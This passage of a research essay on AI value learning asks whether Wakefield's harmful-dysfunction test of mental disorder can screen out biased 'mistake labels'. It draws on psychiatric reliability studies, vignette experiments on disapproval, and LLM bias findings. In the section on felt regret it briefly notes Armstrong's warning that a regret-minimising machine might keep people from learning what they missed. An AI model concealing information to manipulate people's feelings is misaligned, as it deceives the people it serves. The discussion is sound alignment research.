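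Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, asked 72 healthy volunteers to rate and choose between small rewards, punishments and efforts, such as getting a chocolate cookie or climbing five flights of stairs. The volunteers did the tasks again four weeks later. For most parameters, the correlation between the two visits was above 0.5, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for an individual's number to move. The model gives the probability of accepting a trade-off as

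P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(V<sub>pro</sub> − V<sub>con</sub>)</sup>),

where V<sub>pro</sub> is the value of the benefit, V<sub>con</sub> is the size of the cost, and β is how strongly the difference between them affects the choice.

If every value doubles and β halves, the predictions stay the same. A person who accepts nearly every good trade may therefore care a great deal about the outcomes, or may care less and choose more consistently. Jaffré and colleagues acknowledge this, and set up their model to attribute most differences in behaviour to what people value rather than how they choose. This convention is sensible for studying motivation, but in a value learner it would be a normative assumption, and would bias the learner towards treating odd choices as preferences.

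A larger study weakens the hope of comparing people across tasks. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five common tasks to 548 adults in Britain, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. The parameters were stable, with good to excellent agreement between sessions. But parameters that should have measured the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The only exceptions were parameters similar to β, which describe how closely choices follow value. If someone's learning rate in one game is a poor guide to their rate in another, a tester is unlikely to learn much from it about Tuesday's drink.

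Other tasks are less stable. Schulz and Dayan describe an experiment in which a cup of food moved away from chicks at twice the speed they approached it, and came closer only if they backed away. Chicks have a built-in tendency to run towards food, so they failed the task. People have similar tendencies, which psychologists measure with a "go/no-go" task. In the first experiment of *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), the average participant's bias towards approaching rewards fell significantly within three days, while the fitted sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled. A tester who measured people only on the first day would have mistaken the effects of inexperience for a trait.

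*Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025) found that learning parameters were blunted in young people at high risk of depression compared with others. This was a difference between groups, and individual scores were much less reliable. Over the first three sessions, held about nine months apart, the correlations between one session and the next ranged from 0.11 to 0.48, although they improved later. If all of that instability were measurement error, a parameter with a retest correlation of 0.11 could not correlate with anything else at more than √0.11, or about 0.33. Some of the instability probably reflects real changes as the participants grew up, but a filter would then need to measure people again close to the time of the choice it was judging.

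The link to illness is also weak so far. Pike and colleagues found that parameters from only two of their five tasks were related to symptoms, and only slightly. Jaffré and colleagues found a stronger relationship, a correlation of −0.47 between how people valued effort and how fatigued they said they were. Both results concern symptoms people reported at the time, and predicting what will happen to a patient later is harder. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether such a model can identify who will relapse after treatment for anxiety. Brain scans have shown some promise. *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness* (Huys, Browning and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that scanned patients with depression while they looked at emotional faces. Models of how brain regions influence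 each other, fitted to those scans, distinguished patients whose depression later took a good course from those whose depression did not.

Better prediction would help doctors, who mostly agree with their patients that relapse is bad, but a tester could not use it to identify which parameter values are faults. Huys and colleagues point out that an imbalance in learning from good and bad outcomes can lead one person into pathological gambling and help another persist through frequent setbacks. Whether the imbalance is a problem depends partly on how often the person's surroundings reward persistence, which a tester could measure, and partly on what the person is trying to achieve.

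## Can harm be measured before the person's values are known?

Wakefield's harm condition concerns how a person's life goes, which the computational models leave out, but it is hard to apply without knowing the person's values. A tester who finds a dysfunction must then check whether it makes the person worse off. Whether childlessness is bad for someone, for example, depends largely on whether they want children, which is the kind of thing a value learner is trying to find out. The learner therefore needs the person's values to measure harm, the measure of harm to filter the mistake labels, and the labels to learn the values.

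### Why the formula for harm does not help

The natural measure of harm is the value shortfall, which is the best achievable value under R minus the value achieved. Suppose a sober evening is worth 0.8 to the drinker and an evening of drinking is worth 0.2. Each evening he drinks then has a shortfall of 0.6. If the two values are swapped, the shortfall is zero.

On its own, the formula is a poor measure of harm, as the absurd planner-reward pairs show. On the indifferent pair, every policy scores 0, so the shortfall is 0. On the greedy pair, he always takes the action that scores 1, so the shortfall is also 0. On the anti-greedy pair, he scores −1 at each step when he could have scored 0, so the shortfall is 1 at every step. (Armstrong and Mindermann print −1 for this last case, but best minus achieved is 0 − (−1) = 1.) Each pair gives a ruined evening the same shortfall per step as a good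 breakfast. A filter that used the greedy pair would find no harm anywhere and discard every mistake label.

Changing the definition of harm doesn't remove the circularity. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* defines harm as a negative influence on well-being. On one of the main rival accounts, something harms a person if he would have been better off without it. Both definitions require a measure of how well off the person is.

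Measuring harm by distress requires a value judgment. *What are Mental Disorders?* points out that how much suffering counts as excessive varies between periods and cultures, and someone has to set the level. Measuring distress also doesn't identify its cause. For example, a gay man may be depressed only because his family has cut him off and the police may arrest him.

Consider a man whose relationship with another man has been labelled a mistake by a judge. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that his attraction to men does involve a dysfunction, so whether it counts as a disorder depends only on whether it is harmful. The designer can choose among several standards of harm.

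| Standard of harm | Does the relationship harm him? | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| What his society thinks now | Yes | A choice of society |
| What his society would think after reflection | Depends on who reflects, and for how long | An account of good reflection |
| What he values himself | No, if he values the relationship enough | His values, or a rule for trusting his statements |
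| A list of basic goods | Depends on what is on the list | The list and its weights |
| What people would be right to disvalue | No, on any moral theory that accepts gay relationships | The moral theory |

### Society's standards

*Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* quotes Wakefield's original wording as harm "as judged by the standards of the person's culture". By that standard, the relationship counts as harmful in a hostile culture for much the same reason that the judge disliked it.

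In *Addiction, the Concept of Disorder, and Pathways to Harm*, Wakefield (2013) concedes that the wording was "overly simplistic". He imagines that runaway slaves and Soviet dissidents really did have minor brain dysfunctions that made them less tolerant of oppression than other people. The old wording would class them as disordered, because their societies judged their actions harmful. Wakefield now says that those societies misjudged, because running away and protesting were steps towards justice, and that "enlightened contemporaries" could see this. Anyone using this test as a filter in Louisiana in 1851 would have had to identify which contemporaries were enlightened.

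*Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions* (Ballesteros and Batalla, 2024) describes Wakefield's later view, in which the standard for harm is the value claims that survive deeper argument within a culture, rather than people's first reactions. Wakefield still doesn't appeal to values that stand above all cultures. This is a better account of harm, but I don't see how a designer could use it, because mistake labels record what judges think now, and the argument that overturns them may take a century.

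Wakefield also requires the harm to come directly from the dysfunction, which helps more with the test case. A man who loses his speech after a brain injury suffers socially, but kinder treatment would not restore it. The gay man's depression, by contrast, comes from how people treat him. If his life would score 40 out of 100 in a hostile society and 90 in a tolerant one, and his straight neighbour's would score 90 in both, then other people's treatment accounts for the whole loss of 50 points.

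That calculation compares him with himself in a different society, and someone must decide which societies count. The philosopher Neil Levy proposed counting only harm that would persist in almost any environment within reach. Wakefield replies that a New Yorker with a pollen allergy and an Arizonan with a snake phobia both have disorders, even if moving elsewhere would end the harm. Levy's rule would also count the gay man's harm wherever attitudes are slow to change, because no tolerant society would be within reach.

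Ballesteros and Batalla explain that Wakefield judges how much accommodation of autism would be reasonable by its financial cost, by how far other people would have to suppress automatic responses, and by whether it would threaten core values or cherished practices. He concludes that society could not reasonably change enough to make autism's effect on social life negligible. But the core-values criterion depends on what people value at the time, and many people in 1950 would have said that accepting gay couples threatened their core values. A later definition, which Feit quotes in the University at Buffalo's discussion, counts a dysfunction's typical effects under "standard circumstances as judged by social values". It has a similar weakness, because the standard circumstances in a hostile society include that hostility.

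A tester's disapproval may affect the judgment of dysfunction as well as the judgment of harm. *Harmless Dysfunctions and the Problem of Normal Variation* argues that Wakefield implicitly uses harmfulness to tell a dysfunction from normal variation. If testers do the same, the two conditions are not independent checks, and a tester who thinks gay relationships are harmful will also be more likely to find a dysfunction.

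Broad agreement about what is harmful isn't much protection either, because people in hostile societies also agree with each other. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* discusses the philosopher Bill Fulford's observation that people overlook the value judgement in calling a broken leg bad, because nearly everyone shares it.

### The person's own standards

Spitzer's case for removing homosexuality from the DSM relied partly on what gay people said about themselves. In a passage that *Mental Disorder* quotes, he argued that psychiatrists could not insist on calling people sick if they "insist that they are well" and show no general impairment in social effectiveness. This gives the right result for a contented gay man, but works less well for the depressed one, who would have to persuade the tester that the police and his family are the cause of his depression.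 An anorexic patient may also insist that she is well, and her case would then depend on her social effectiveness, which other people judge.

A person's own standards can also conflict with ordinary medical usage. Dussault (2021), in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, discusses infertility in someone who wants to be infertile. Most people would still call her infertility a disorder, even though it takes away nothing she values. Dussault argues that Wakefield's revised view makes such cases harder for Wakefield to handle in Western cultures, which value individual choice highly. This is a serious problem for someone analysing the word "disorder", but "no harm" is the correct answer for a value learner, because nothing has gone wrong by her own values. A designer therefore has good reason to prefer the person's standard to the culture's, even where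 the culture's is closer to how doctors talk.

But the person's own standard is R, which the learner is still trying to infer, so using it to measure harm is circular unless the learner can trust what she says about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people describe their values differently when questions come in a different order, and that people can be blind to their own biases. A designer who decides to believe her answers must also decide which questions and which day's answers to rely on.

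### A list of goods, or a moral theory

A designer could avoid asking anyone by writing down what is good for people: health, freedom from pain, liberty, friendship, love. If g<sub>i</sub> is how much of each good a person has and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight, then

R<sub>list</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>g<sub>i</sub>,

and harm is any loss in this total. The formula makes plain that the list is itself a reward function, which the designer has chosen instead of learning it. At least other people can read it and object.

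Whether a gay man counts as harmed can depend on a single entry in the list. Spitzer's argument put love above reproduction, but Wakefield notes that the older case for harm included a gay couple's inability to have biological children together, which social tolerance would not change. The man is unharmed if the list includes love but not biological children with one's partner. If it includes both, he has lost something, whether or not he ever wanted it. In the University at Buffalo's discussion, Kershnar shares some of the intuition behind such lists, suggesting that glandular fever closes off options even for a patient who doesn't want them.

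The philosophers Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe want a more openly moral standard. On their definition, a state is a disease only if it involves a dysfunction that "is, or would be, properly disvalued" (quoted in Wakefield and Conrad, 2019, *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?*). The word "properly" is meant to exclude prejudice. If a hostile society disvalues the man's attraction but cannot justify doing so, he has no disease.

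Powell and Scarffe treat rational justification as an objective method, a claim that *Whose values?* (2019) criticises. Defenders of Powell and Scarffe can reasonably answer that people's bad arguments in the past are no reason to stop arguing. The practical difficulty for a filter is that a designer with a moral theory good enough to recognise improper disapproval could apply it directly to the judges' labels and would hardly need to look for dysfunctions.

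Ballesteros and Batalla add a case in which harm is real but a poor guide to mistakes. The philosopher Jean Améry survived Auschwitz and refused the diagnosis of concentration camp syndrome that psychiatrists usually gave to survivors. More than twenty years after his torture, he could not trust the world or look to the future. Ballesteros and Batalla consider this plausible evidence of a dysfunction, and it left him lonely. He also deliberately held on to his resentment, because he wanted the perpetrators to face the moral truth of their crimes. His condition would count as a disorder under Wakefield's test, so a filter would keep a label that called his refusal to forgive a mistake, though he did not consider it one. People value things other than their own well-being, so even a perfect measure of well-being would wrongly mark some of their deliberate sacrifices as mistakes.

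### Taking felt regret as true

Perhaps a learner could trust expressions of felt regret, which is a person's own feeling or statement that they chose wrongly. The drinker expresses it on many mornings. Armstrong has explored the assumption that such expressions are true, using a simple example about a gift in which regret means unhappiness with how things turned out.

A man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the iPhone. Speaking is an action, so he may also care about what he says. In a slightly simplified notation, three numbers describe his values:

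- a is how much more he values the sword than the iPhone;
- b<sub>s</sub> is how much more he values saying "happy" than "unhappy" once he has the sword;
- b<sub>i</sub> is the same difference once he has the iPhone.

Armstrong allows two planners. The rational one picks the remark the man values more, and the anti-rational one picks the remark he values less.

| | Rational planner | Anti-rational planner |
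|---|---|---|
| From his remarks alone | b<sub>s</sub> ≥ 0, b<sub>i</sub> ≤ 0, a unknown | b<sub>s</sub> ≤ 0, b<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, a unknown |
| If felt regret is true | The same, and a ≥ 0 | The same, and a ≥ 0 |

His remarks alone do not determine a, because he might like saying those words whatever he thinks of swords. The assumption about regret rules out every account on which he prefers the iPhone. It does not rule out the account on which he is anti-rational, meaning that he wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but is so bad at lying that he always tells the truth.

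This does not affect the choice of the man's next present, since both accounts recommend a sword. It would matter for a machine that helped him with his conversation, because on the second account the machine should help him lie. Armstrong's remedy is to let the man influence which gift he gets. If he works to get the sword and then says he is glad, a single rational planner explains both actions. The anti-rational account now requires a more complicated planner, one that is rational about swords but anti-rational about speech. A preference for simple explanations, which could not decide between the accounts by itself, now favors the rational one.

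The assumption is only sometimes true. A man who unwraps an iPhone in front of a beloved but formal aunt will say he is delighted even if he isn't. Once the learner needs a long list of such exceptions, the sensible account also becomes complicated and loses some of its advantage in simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, and assuming that their answers are true. He also warns that regret has to be balanced against other assumptions, or the result is a machine that merely minimises regret. It might do this by making sure that nobody finds out what they missed.

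Shame is a worse problem than politeness, because an ashamed person means what he says. Suppose the gay man grew up believing that his desires were sinful, and tells his priest that he wishes he had stayed away from his partner. The drinker has similar regrets about his drinking. If we assume that sincere regret is always correct, then both men made mistakes, and the learner has picked up the disapproval of the people who taught the gay man to be ashamed. A filter that looks for hostile judges would miss this label, because the label comes from the gay man himself.

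People learn most of their values from others, so a designer who discounted any regret learned from others would also discount evidence of those values. For example, a father who hits his son and is ashamed the next day learned that shame from somebody, but it is still good evidence of what he cares about.

A more promising test seems to be whether the regret would persist without the disapproval. The drinker would probably still regret his hangovers in a town where everyone drank, while the gay man might stop regretting his relationship in a more accepting city. But the father might also stop feeling ashamed in a town where everyone hit their children, and few people would conclude that his shame had never reflected his values.

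### Estimating values and harm together

A designer might try to estimate a person's values and the harm of their choices together. The learner starts with provisional values and uses them to measure harm. It keeps the mistake labels on harmful choices, uses those labels to revise the values, and repeats until nothing changes. Philosophers have long recommended a similar back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases, which they call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann consider reflective equilibrium underdefined as a way of finding a person's reward function.

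The evening drink is again a mistake on the health pair but not on the drink pair. Suppose a tester has already found a dysfunction, so only harm is in doubt. An evening's drinking has a shortfall of 1 on the health pair and 0 on the drink pair, so the expected harm equals w, the weight on the health pair. Three judges have called the drink a mistake and two have called it sensible. As before, each "mistake" multiplies the odds of the health pair by 4, and each "sensible" now divides them by 4.

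One filter keeps the three mistake labels only if w is above 50%. A weaker filter always keeps them but multiplies the odds by 4<sup>w</sup> for each, so a label counts for less when the expected harm is small. Neither filter affects the two labels marking the drink as sensible. Each round goes back to the starting weight, so no label counts twice.

| Starting weight on the health pair | Final weight, no filter | Final weight, cut-off at 50% | Final weight, gentler filter |
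|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 4% | 5% |
| 60% | 86% | 86% | 15% |
| 80% | 94% | 94% | 92% |

Without a filter, all three learners conclude that the drinker values his health. With the cut-off, the learner that starts at 40% estimates too little harm to keep the mistake labels, and without them its estimate of harm never rises. It settles at 4%, while a learner that starts at 60% with the same five labels settles at 86%. Further rounds change neither result. The gentler filter only moves the starting point that divides these two outcomes to somewhere between 60% and 80%.

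The arithmetic would be the same for a gay man in 1950 with three hostile judges and two friendly ones, if we replaced the health pair with an account on which he really values celibacy. For him, the low answers are correct, and the learner without a filter is badly wrong. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes him from the drinker, so the result depends on the starting weight, and choosing that weight means making a normative assumption.

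Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related method as a promising first try. It starts from Boltzmann rationality, which treats the drinker's regular evenings as a preference, and then adapts the planner to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable starting point for many purposes, but starting from the greedy pair would not work, because the expected harm would be zero and the filter would never keep a label.

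Mistake labels that don't depend on a judgment about harm could make the procedure more stable. Suppose the gay man misreads a timetable and misses the train to his partner's town, and a friend calls this a mistake. The label implies that he wanted to get there, which is evidence that he values the relationship, and the learner can use it without first deciding whether the relationship harms him. The drinker's ordinary errors are harder to interpret. If he misreads the clock and reaches the off-licence after it has closed, a friend might call it a mistake or a lucky escape, depending on what she already thinks of his drinking. A hostile neighbour could likewise call the missed train a lucky escape.

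## Do people who apply these tests keep disapproval out of their answers?

A filter needs ratings of dysfunction and harm, and people will supply most of them, directly or as training data for a language model. Experimenters use vignettes, short descriptions of a case, to study how people make such ratings. They write several versions that differ in one detail and give each version to different people. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference.

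The results so far are mixed. People's judgments of disorder respond to evidence of dysfunction, much as Wakefield's analysis predicts, and they change little when people hear that a society dislikes a condition. But people rate the same symptoms as more dysfunctional when the patient is immoral.

### Judges respond to evidence of dysfunction

Conduct disorder is a diagnosis for young people who repeatedly fight, steal, lie or play truant. Most adults disapprove of this behaviour, so the diagnosis is a good one to check for labels based on disapproval. The fourth edition of the DSM listed behaviours that were enough for the diagnosis, but its text told clinicians not to make the diagnosis when the behaviour was only a reaction to bad surroundings.

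In *Disorder attribution and clinical judgment in the assessment of adolescent antisocial behavior* (1999), Wakefield, Kirk and colleagues gave 250 social work students vignettes about a young person who met the criteria. Some versions suggested an internal dysfunction and others a normal response to a difficult environment. In *Health and Disease* (2026), a review of experiments on these concepts, Varga, Latham and Machery report that participants in this series of studies were more likely to find a disorder when the vignette pointed to a dysfunction.

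A later experiment of the same kind shows how large the difference can be. In it, 117 graduate students in psychology and social work, who averaged nearly four years of clinical experience, read about two children. Carlos, aged 12, bullies classmates and has used a baseball bat in a fight. Judy, aged 13, shoplifts, lies and runs away from home. In one version, Carlos has joined a gang for protection and Judy is avoiding a relative who threatens to abuse her. In another, Carlos attacks members of his own gang as well as its rivals, and stays violent when he spends several months somewhere safer.

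| What the vignette described | Judges who found a disorder in Carlos | Judges who found a disorder in Judy |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour only | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| The behaviour as a reaction to surroundings | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| The behaviour with signs of dysfunction | 95.2% | 90.6% |

The judges distinguished having a disorder from needing help. In every version, at least 88% said the young person needed professional help. When Carlos was only protecting himself, almost half still expected him to go on behaving badly as an adult, but hardly any of them said he had a disorder.

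These results are encouraging because the judges made good use of evidence about how a person behaves when the surroundings change, the kind of evidence that would have exposed Cartwright's error. But the experimenters supplied that evidence, and the judges only had to believe it. Someone testing a mistake label will often know little more than the behaviour, and the judges were divided on the version that told them little more than that. Cartwright would also have described the runaway slave in the same terms as the dysfunction version.

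People can follow Wakefield's evolutionary reasoning when someone explains it to them. Varga and colleagues describe an experiment by Béghin and Faucher in which participants read about people with the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression or anorexia. Participants who learned that the symptoms came from a mechanism doing what it had evolved to do tended not to call the condition a dysfunction. The explanation made no difference for antisocial personality disorder. Varga and colleagues suggest that people find it implausible that evolution would favour antisocial behaviour in a social species. Participants may also have been reluctant to call such behaviour healthy because they disapproved of it, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

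### Society's opinion and the patient's own

In an experiment by Edouard Machery, a philosopher who co-wrote that review, participants read about people on Corsica who had purple eyes because of a genetic mutation. In some versions these people saw colours poorly, and in others their eyes worked normally. The other islanders either disliked the eye colour or did not mind it. Participants were more inclined to call purple eyes a disease if the eyes worked badly, but the islanders' opinion made no detectable difference.

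People moralise more about sexual desire than about eye colour, so it is a better test. Varga, Latham and Stegenga (2025), in *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, gave 392 Americans a vignette about Sarah or Martin, who had unusually high or low sexual desire. The vignettes also varied in whether the cause was biological or social, whether the character minded the condition, and whether their society minded it. Society's opinion had no overall effect on ratings of dysfunction or disorder. It did affect dysfunction ratings in combination with three of the other details, but the researchers could not interpret the pattern. They also found no sign that participants judged women's desire differently from men's, though they suspect that their vignettes were too sanitised to reveal such attitudes.

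These experiments test only whether people adopt disapproval that they read about. Someone who reads that an imaginary society dislikes low desire may not dislike it herself. The psychiatrists who diagnosed homosexuality as a disorder in 1950 shared their society's disapproval of it, and the filter has to catch errors made by people in their position.

The patient's own opinion of the condition clearly affected ratings of disorder, which averaged 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 7 when Sarah or Martin minded the condition and 3.16 when they did not. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for ratings of dysfunction. So participants seem to have let the patient's feelings affect their judgment of whether something had failed, and then based their answer about disorder on that judgment.

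An experiment on decision-making, which the 2026 review also discusses, shows the same route more fully. Its 347 participants read about Katie, who makes every decision by quick intuition and almost never manages to deliberate, even when she tries. Her incapacity was the same in every version, but the versions varied in its cause, whether her decisions turned out well, whether she minded deciding this way, and whether her society approved.

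| Detail of the vignette | Average rating of dysfunction | Average rating of disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Her decisions turn out well | 3.70 | 2.99 |
| Her decisions turn out badly | 5.43 | 4.03 |
| She is content with how she decides | 4.16 | 3.19 |
| She is unhappy with how she decides | 4.97 | 3.83 |

Society's opinion again had no detectable effect. But participants on average disagreed that Katie's decision-making was dysfunctional when she was successful and agreed when she was not, relative to the scale's midpoint of 4. Once the researchers took these dysfunction ratings into account, her success and her feelings no longer predicted the ratings of disorder.

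In Wakefield's test, a lost job or a broken relationship counts as harm. The people who judged Katie also treated such losses as evidence of dysfunction, so a filter that used their answers on both harm and dysfunction would count the same misfortune twice. *Harmless Dysfunctions and the Problem of Normal Variation* suggests that Wakefield may do this implicitly, and ordinary people appear to do it too.

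A more charitable explanation is that participants took Katie's failures as evidence about how well her mind works. That could explain why outcomes affected their answers, but it is harder to see why her contentment should be evidence about her ability to deliberate.

Letting the patient's feelings influence the rating could help a value learner find out what the person values, but those feelings may themselves come from disapproval. If testers treat a gay man's attraction as they treated Sarah's desire, they will rate it as more dysfunctional when he is ashamed of it. They may also be too willing to accept an anorexic patient's insistence that she is well.

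The patient's opinion may matter less when the evidence of a fault is plain. The review describes an experiment about a man named Adam, who either has malformed sperm that cannot fertilise an egg or has ADHD. Nearly everyone judged the infertile Adam's reproductive system dysfunctional, whether he was upset or was relieved not to need a vasectomy, but participants were much more likely to call his attention dysfunctional if he minded having ADHD because it kept him from the fast-paced job he wanted.

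One explanation is that people think differently about bodies and minds. Varga and colleagues also offer a simpler one. The vignette described exactly what was wrong with Adam's sperm but didn't describe any failed mechanism behind his ADHD. If that explains the difference, people rely on the patient's feelings when they lack better evidence. Better evidence would then help, but nobody knows the mechanism behind most mistake labels.

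### Disapproval of the patient

The most worrying result comes from an experiment that made participants themselves disapprove of someone. Varga, Latham and Machery, in *They Had It Coming!*, asked 387 people about Alex, a 45-year-old man who had either disruptive anxiety or trouble keeping an erection. The vignette presented Alex as evil, morally ordinary or saintly. The saintly Alex had given up a comfortable life to fight poverty and illiteracy. Some participants read only about his symptoms, while others also read about the failing system, such as blood vessels that did not work properly.

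People were readier to call a man's condition a disease when he was evil, which may be because they think of disease as something that bad people deserve. The opposite result was also plausible, since people who want to blame an evil man might refuse to call his condition a disease if that could excuse him.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Evil | Ordinary | Saintly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex is healthy | 2.51 | 3.85 | 3.77 |
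| The affected system is healthy | 1.93 | 2.77 | 2.54 |
| Alex has a disease or disorder | 5.79 | 4.86 | 5.39 |
| The affected system has a disease or disorder | 5.80 | 4.98 | 4.95 |
| The condition is dysfunctional | 5.31 | 4.57 | 4.84 |
| His anxiety is harmful | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.42 |
| His erection problem is harmful | 3.26 | 4.00 | 3.69 |
| Alex deserves the condition | 5.10 | 1.71 | 1.47 |

The differences between the ratings of the evil and the ordinary Alex are too large to attribute to chance, except for how harmful the erection problem was. The saintly Alex got no better ratings than the ordinary one. His rating for having a disease fell between those of the other two, which the researchers found puzzling and think may be a sampling error.

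Disapproval made people more willing to find a dysfunction, so the filter would tend to keep labels that stem from disapproval when it should throw them out.

Requiring harm as well as dysfunction could make this worse. Suppose a tester finds a dysfunction or a harm whenever she rates it above 5, and ratings follow a bell curve around the table's averages for anxiety. (The dysfunction averages cover both of Alex's conditions, so this is a rough calculation.) She would find a dysfunction in the evil Alex 59% of the time and in the ordinary one 38% of the time. If her ratings of harm were independent of her ratings of dysfunction, the evil Alex would meet both requirements 28% of the time and the ordinary one 8%. If the two ratings rose and fell together as closely as possible, the figures would be 48% and 22%. In both cases, adding the harm requirement reduces the rate by a larger proportion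 for the ordinary Alex, whom nobody disapproves of, than for the evil one.

Varga and colleagues had hoped that describing the mechanism would reduce the influence of Alex's character on participants' answers, but they found no sign that it did. The description did make participants surer that the affected system was diseased, raising that rating from 4.77 to 5.72. With only about 32 readers for each of the 12 versions, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in that influence. Still, a designer should not assume that adding medical detail to a label will remove the tester's bias.

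Some participants may have had better reasons for their answers than a belief that bad people deserve to be ill. They might have thought that an evil man's actions make him anxious, or that his wickedness was itself a symptom. That could explain why they judged him less healthy overall, but it is a less natural explanation for why they judged his blood vessels less healthy.

Alex's character was also unrelated to his symptoms, whereas Cartwright disapproved of the very act he called a symptom. The 2026 review suggests that the same effect might help explain why psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. The researchers point out that disapproval in real life may well have a stronger effect than a few sentences about a stranger. They tested only laypeople, so the effect on clinicians could be larger or smaller.

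### Stigma, causes and cures

Most of these experiments used only a few cases, but in *What is a mental disorder?* Jesse Tse and Nick Haslam surveyed 600 people, chosen to represent the American population, about 61 conditions. Some participants rated how far each condition was a mental disorder, a mental illness or something similar. Others rated them on 11 features, such as how much distress they caused and whether most people would want to avoid someone who had them. Tse and Haslam combined the features into four dimensions and used these to predict the ratings of disorder.

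| Dimension | What it covers | Weight in predicting "mental disorder" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Distress, impairment, severity, need for psychiatric treatment | 0.48 |
| Rarity | How unusual the condition is | 0.26 |
| Stigma and blame | Whether others avoid the person, blame the person or suffer from the condition | 0.22 |
| Cause | Life experiences more than biology | 0.13 |

Together the four dimensions accounted for 73% of the variation between conditions. Stigma and blame helped predict which conditions people called disorders even after allowing for harm, though they mattered less than half as much as harm did. People may also avoid someone they already consider disordered, so this doesn't prove that stigma causes the judgement. The weight on harm probably overstates the role of harm alone, since saying that someone needs psychiatric treatment is close to saying that they have a disorder.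 The survey didn't ask about dysfunction, so it can't show whether stigma would still matter once people had considered that.

Participants also disagreed with DSM-5 about many conditions. On average, they rejected 11 of the 37 conditions taken from it, including insomnia and gender dysphoria, and accepted nine of the 24 that it does not list, including jealousy and low self-esteem. (The paper counts 11 accepted conditions, but two of those are in the manual.) A filter based on the public's concept of disorder would therefore keep a different set of labels from one based on the DSM's, even if the testers were unbiased.

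People's judgments of disorder also depend on how the problem is described. De Block, Dewitte and Hens (2023), in *Causes or Cures*, told 1,377 people about Jada, a six-year-old who has trouble paying attention and is easily scared by new situations. Ratings of disorder averaged 4.70 when a doctor linked the problem to a gene, 4.36 when he linked it to an accident and 4.31 when he linked it to bullying. Favoring genetic causes is a poor way to identify dysfunction, since an accident in infancy could easily have damaged the child's brain.

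The proposed treatment also affected the ratings. Jada's rating was 4.60 if the doctor prescribed a pill and 4.31 if he prescribed a well-structured environment. All these differences are small, at most about three-tenths of the usual spread between participants. A designer could still reasonably hide the recommended treatment from testers, because a prescription shows what the doctor believes and is weak evidence that he is right. In the 1950s, for example, doctors gave some gay men hormones to suppress their desires, and a tester who read the doctors' notes might have taken the treatment as a sign of a real disorder.

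The 2026 review describes an experiment in which people called the sperm condition a disease when they read a general description of it, but not when they read about a named man consulting his doctor. A mistake label is always about a particular person and choice. If testers judge particular cases differently from general descriptions, a designer can't check their reliability by asking them about conditions in general.

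### Clinicians

Experts do not seem to rely on a strict idea of dysfunction either. The review cites interviews in which clinicians and patients explained what they thought mental disorders were. Almost none mentioned a biological fault. Instead, they talked about impaired functioning, meaning trouble with work, relationships and other social roles. Disapproval can easily influence judgments about how people fill their social roles, as with the wife who will not obey.

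Experts and laypeople also draw the boundary in different places. *What is a mental disorder?* describes a Finnish survey in which psychiatrists considered addictions diseases and laypeople did not. Whether a label marking the drinker's evening as a symptom passes might therefore depend on which group the designer hired. None of the groups surveyed considered homosexuality a disease. That is the right answer, but it should give a designer little reassurance, because the survey does not show what the same people would have said if they had grown up disapproving of homosexuality.

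Clinicians who use the same criteria still disagree about individual patients. In the trials of DSM-5 before its publication, which Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

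where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agreed and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on whom they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and only 0.28 for major depression.

If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on about 70% of patients, compared with 58% by chance. But when one diagnosed depression, the other would agree only about half the time.

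OpenAI reported similar-looking figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies in conversations about serious mental health problems, including possible psychosis and mania, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These are raw percentages, so they may include a good deal of chance agreement. The clinicians were also judging whether a reply was good, which is easier in some ways than judging whether the user had a disorder.

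Neither set of figures measures disapproval. Clinicians can disagree for other reasons, and sharing a disapproval makes them agree more often. A designer who chose testers for their high agreement might therefore end up with people who all disapprove of the same things, and a majority vote would not remove the errors they share.

### Language models

Language models will probably do most of the testing, and the evidence about them is more indirect. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's social group but keeping the medical details the same. For some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients, the models recommended a mental health assessment six or seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

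Recommending an assessment is not the same as diagnosing a disorder. A model might recommend one because these groups have higher rates of depression, which reflect how others treat them as much as their own minds. But a filter that worked this way would be more likely to treat a gay man's choices as mistakes than his straight neighbour's on the same evidence, which is what it was supposed to prevent.

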